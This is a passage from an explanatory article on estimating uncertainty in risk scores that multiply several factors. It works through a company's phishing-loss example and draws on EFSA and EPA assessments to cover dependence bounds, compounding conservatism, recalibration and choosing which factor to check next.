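| Click | 4% | 1.25 | 3.2% | factor of 1.2 |
| Password after a click | 25% | 2.0 | 12.5% | factor of 1.5 |
| Theft with a password | 1% | not measured | 1% | factor of 5, by the expert's judgement |
| Average loss per theft | $200,000 | not measured | $200,000 | unknown |

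### Correcting the measured factors

The company corrects each measured factor by dividing it by its calibration ratio. The three ratios multiply to 2, so the estimated total falls from $1 million to $500,000. Multiplying averages is exact here because each rate covers only the cases that reached that step. Emails times clicks per email times stolen passwords per click equals the number of stolen passwords, which is 250 a year.

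If the errors are independent and lognormal, the logarithms of the ranges combine like standard deviations:

$$\sqrt{(\ln 1.1)^2 + (\ln 1.2)^2 + (\ln 1.5)^2} = 0.455$$

Since $e^{0.455}$ is 1.6, the company knows the number of stolen passwords to within a factor of 1.6. The middle estimate for the number of thefts is 2.5 a year, and the expert's range widens the uncertainty to a factor of 5.3.

None of this limits the fifth factor, the average loss per theft. The 2.5 thefts could cost $2,500 or $250 million, so the total has no limit without an outside limit on that factor. The company can only assume a range for it. The table shows the effect of three such ranges, all with a median of $200,000.

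| Assumed range of the average loss, either way | Range of the total, either way | Expected loss per theft, no limit | Expected loss per theft, limit of $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor of 10 | factor of 17 | $0.53 million | $0.33 million |
| factor of 20 | factor of 31 | $1.05 million | $0.34 million |
| factor of 100 | factor of 134 | $10.1 million | $0.30 million |

Without a limit, the expected loss depends mostly on a range that somebody had to guess. In the last column, thieves can never take more than $2 million at once, because the company keeps no more than that in the account. The expected loss is then about $0.3 million whichever range the company assumes. Collier and Reistle show the same effect for an uncertain probability, which can't exceed 1. Cutting off a lognormal distribution at 1 lowers its mean from 0.5 to 0.33.

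The limit doesn't make the $200,000 median any more reliable, and it helps less with bad cases. At 13 thefts a year, the top of the range, losses of $2 million each would total about $27 million, more than 50 times the corrected estimate.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

The ranges for the total assume independent errors. If the company assumes a factor of 20 for the average loss and all the errors are fully shared, the total is uncertain by a factor of 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 5 × 20 = 198 instead of 31. Analysts often don't know how strong the dependence is, but they can calculate how much it could change the range for the total.

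If two events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 are independent, both happen with probability 0.12. Without that assumption, the joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.3. It can't exceed 0.3 because the two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. It can be 0 because the two probabilities add up to less than 1, so the events may never coincide. Events with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 would have to coincide at least half of the time. The limits given earlier for a chain extend this to $n$ events. The joint probability is at most the smallest of the separate probabilities and at least their sum minus $n-1$, or 0 if that is negative.

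Ferson and colleagues add that an analyst who knows only the direction of the dependence can narrow the range. For the two events above, the joint probability is between 0.12 and 0.3 if the dependence is positive and between 0 and 0.12 if it is negative. They also warn that not every correlation is possible. For these events it must be between −0.53 and 0.80, and an analyst who entered −1 would calculate a joint probability of −0.10.

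For quantities such as probabilities and severities that vary from case to case, the unknown part of the average product is the covariance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For positive quantities with coefficients of variation $c_X$ and $c_Y$, it follows that

$$\frac{E[XY]}{E[X]E[Y]} \;\le\; 1 + c_X c_Y$$

In the earlier example with ordinary and severe cases, the coefficients were 8.3 and 9.0, which gives a limit of 76. The total was 76 times too low, so the error was as large as it could have been.

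Hössjer and Sjölander (2021), in *Sharp Lower and Upper Bounds for the Covariance of Bounded Random Variables*, derive a limit that needs only the averages and the highest and lowest possible values. If $X$ lies between 0 and $b$, and $Y$ between 0 and $d$, then

$$\text{Cov}(X, Y) \;\le\; \min\big[E(X)\,(d - E(Y)),\; (b - E(X))\,E(Y)\big]$$

For the events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the covariance can be at most 0.18. Adding the product of the probabilities, 0.12, again gives a maximum joint probability of 0.3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a looser limit here, 0.34, but it gives the tighter limit when the values cluster near their averages. An analyst who knows both the averages and the variances should therefore calculate both limits and use the smaller.

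For three or more nonnegative factors, the expected product is highest when all the factors rise and fall together, as Bernard, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Coskewness under dependence uncertainty*. For five lognormal factors with a log standard deviation of 0.5, this maximum is 23 times the product of the medians, compared with 1.87 times under independence. The minimum equals the product of the medians and occurs when the factors always offset each other exactly.

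We may be able to conclude very little about a product of many factors from their means and covariances alone. Rujeerapaiboon, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables*, study the chance that a product of non-negative factors is very low. They prove that, beyond a certain number of factors, the upper limit on this chance is 100%, which rules nothing out.

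Positive and negative correlations between errors can have effects of very different sizes. In *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) calculated the probability that a safety margin for pesticide residues was below 500. The probability was 37% when errors in exposure and toxicity were independent, 40% when their correlation was 1, and 16% when it was −1.

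### Cautious values for every factor

The earlier example with five factors showed that entering a cautious value for each factor makes the product far more cautious than any of those values. If three independent lognormal factors have the same log standard deviation $s$ and each is entered at its 95th percentile, the log of the product is $3 \times 1.645s$ above its median. The standard deviation of that log is $\sqrt{3}\,s$, so the product is $1.645\sqrt{3} = 2.85$ standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.8th percentile. To put the product at its 95th percentile, the analyst would enter each factor at about its 83rd.

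Under some kinds of dependence, multiplying three factors at their 95th percentiles can instead give a result below the 95th percentile of the true product. The result is still at or above the 85th percentile, whatever the dependence. The true product can exceed the calculated one only if at least one factor exceeds its entered value, and the chance of that is at most 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%.

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* applies this rule to melamine, a toxic chemical, in chocolate eaten by one-year-olds. It combines a high concentration in milk powder, a high share of milk powder in the chocolate, a large daily portion and a low body weight:

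$$\frac{3750 \times 0.295 \times 0.095}{5.6} = 18.8 \text{ mg per kg of body weight}$$

The chances that the true worst-case values are more extreme than these are at most 3.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 2%. The chance that the worst-case exposure is above 18.8 is therefore at most 10%. The analyst can reach this bound without a full distribution for any factor or any assumption about dependence.

The method gives a wide range. EFSA used it in *Risks for animal and human health*, an assessment of a group of industrial chemicals, but noted that its limits are much wider than those from a more refined analysis. In the phishing example, the upper ends of the first four ranges multiply to about 25 thefts a year. The chance that the true number is higher is at most 20% however the errors are related, and only 1.2% if they are independent. To extend this to the total loss, the company would need a value for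 the fifth factor and the chance that the factor exceeds it. If nobody can give that chance, it could be 100%, and the rule gives no limit.

Risk assessments of contaminated sites in the United States provide some evidence of how much caution builds up in real scores. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants no more than 5–10% of exposed people to exceed its target risk after a clean-up, but its cautious assumptions lead to far stricter clean-ups. Dawoud and Purucker (1996), in *Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models*, compared results calculated from the EPA's standard values with simulated 95th percentiles for 16 kinds of exposure. In 13 of them, the EPA's result was between 0.7 and 1.8 times the 95th percentile, so any excess was usually moderate. This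 is probably partly because some of the standard values, such as a body weight of 70 kg, are close to average.

The largest excess, a factor of 7.2, was for adults swallowing soil. Compounding was only part of the cause. The EPA assumed that adults swallow 100 mg of soil a day and that all of it is contaminated, while the highest values in the simulation were 50 mg a day and a contaminated fraction of one half. The EPA's product of these two factors was therefore four times the highest possible in the simulation.

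### Correcting each factor or the product

Correcting the factors one by one can't repair an error that comes from how they combine. In the example where the total was 76 times too low, both factors had a calibration ratio of 1, so there was nothing to correct in either factor. An analyst who compares the product with actual losses will find the error.

The analyst can correct the product directly in two ways. The first is to multiply every score by 76, which makes the total right but leaves severe cases 9% too low and ordinary cases about 455 times too high. The second is to replace each score with the average loss among cases that had that score. This changes the ordinary cases from 0.06 to 0.01 and the severe ones from 59.90 to 5,000, which makes every score right.

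The second method works because the two groups already had different scores, so only the levels were wrong. If the severity model had also given every case the average loss per event, 8,349, all cases would have scored 0.00599 × 8,349 = 50.01. Recalibration could not then have separated them, because it gives cases with the same score the same corrected score.

Multiplication itself can erase such differences. A case with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 1,000 has the same score, 100, as one with a probability of 0.001 and a severity of 100,000. Suppose the first score is right, but the second case's true probability is 0.0005, so its score should be 50. If the two kinds of case are equally common, recalibrating the product gives both the average of their true scores, 75. Correcting the probabilities instead would give 100 for the first and 50 for the second.

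Analysts usually require that a recalibration never reverses the order of two scores. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, apart from ties, such a recalibration can't change which cases are above any cutoff. An agency that protects the ten highest-scoring sites will therefore protect the same ten, even if the new scores are much more accurate. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also recommend fitting the recalibration on separate data, because a score can look better calibrated than it is on the data used to train it.

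### A check against past totals

Correcting the product requires a record of actual losses. Suppose an insurer reports that similar companies lose an average of $250,000 a year to phishing, half of the corrected estimate. If the thefts in the record are independent, its relative error from chance is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c^2}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the expected number of thefts and $c$ is the coefficient of variation of the losses. The 1 reflects chance in the number of thefts, and $c^2$ reflects chance in their size. For 100 thefts, the error is 14% if $c$ is 1 and 51% if $c$ is 5, roughly the value for the ransom demands in the previous section. It is 290% if $c$ is 29, as in the example where one event in 1,000 costs a billion. A record of that kind is nearly useless as a check on the total.

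Similar companies also differ from this one, and a longer record doesn't remove the resulting error. Suppose the company judges the insurer's figure to be accurate to within a factor of 4 for its own case, while the product score is uncertain by a factor of 31. Weighting each estimate by its inverse variance on the log scale gives the insurer's figure 86% of the weight. The combined estimate is $276,000, uncertain by a factor of 3.6. If the company had measured all its factors and knew the total to within a factor of 1.6, the insurer's figure would get only 10% of the weight.

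This calculation assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. If the expert chose the 1% with the insurer's report in mind, the company would be counting the same evidence twice. Either figure may also be deliberately cautious, as banks' downturn loss estimates are, and the company should allow for that before it treats the gap as an error.

A past total can be a poor estimate of the current one if conditions have changed. According to collectSPACE, a NASA study found that the space shuttle's risk of a catastrophe late in the programme was 1 in 90, a tenth of the risk on its first flight. The average risk over all flights would have overestimated the risk of the later ones.

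Even an accurate total doesn't show which factor is wrong. The insurer's figure implies that a stolen password costs the company $1,000 on average instead of $2,000. The chance that a stolen password leads to a theft may be 0.5% instead of 1%, or the average loss per theft may be $100,000 instead of $200,000. The difference matters if the company is considering a $100,000 limit on transfers. The limit would halve the losses if every theft costs $200,000, but it would change nothing if every theft costs $100,000.

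### Choosing the next factor to check

Because independent log errors add, so do their variances. If $s_j$ is the log standard deviation of factor $j$, its share of the total's uncertainty is

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{s_j^2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2}$$

The table gives the shares for the phishing score, assuming a factor of 20 for the average loss. The last column shows how uncertain the total would be if the company knew that row's factor exactly.

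| Factor | Share of the variance | Range of the total if known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Emails per year | 0.1% | factor of 31 |
| Click | 0.3% | factor of 31 |
| Password after a click | 1.4% | factor of 30 |
| Theft with a password | 22% | factor of 21 |
| Average loss per theft | 76% | factor of 5.3 |

More work on the three measured factors would barely reduce the uncertainty of the total. The company should look for data on losses instead, and a rough check would be enough. If the losses have a coefficient of variation of 1, records of 16 thefts would reduce the uncertainty of the average to a factor of about 1.5 and the uncertainty of the total to a factor of 5.6. The expert's judgement would then account for 87% of the remaining variance, so it should be checked next.

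This ranking depends on the ranges being accurate. According to NASA's guide, experts who try to give a 90% range often give something closer to a 50% range. If that happened here, the real 90% range for the chance of theft would be a factor of 51 instead of 5. The chance of theft would then account for 63% of the variance and the average loss for 36%, so the company should check the expert's judgement first. When errors are correlated, each factor's share also includes its covariances with the others, so the best thing to check can be a source that several factors rely on.

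EFSA uses a similar ranking to decide how much effort to spend on expert judgements. The factors that contribute most to the uncertainty may get a formal procedure with selected experts, those of medium importance a simpler one, and the rest a quick assessment.

Checking a factor that accounts for a large share of the variance doesn't always help. For cancer risks from contaminated groundwater, Dawoud and Purucker found that the time people stay in one home accounted for 77% to 92% of the variance. They didn't expect more data to reduce this variance, because people really do stay for different lengths of time. More data could still improve an estimate of the average stay, and a total over many households depends on that average. An analyst should therefore compare possible checks by how much variance each would remove from the quantity being estimated, and how much each would cost.
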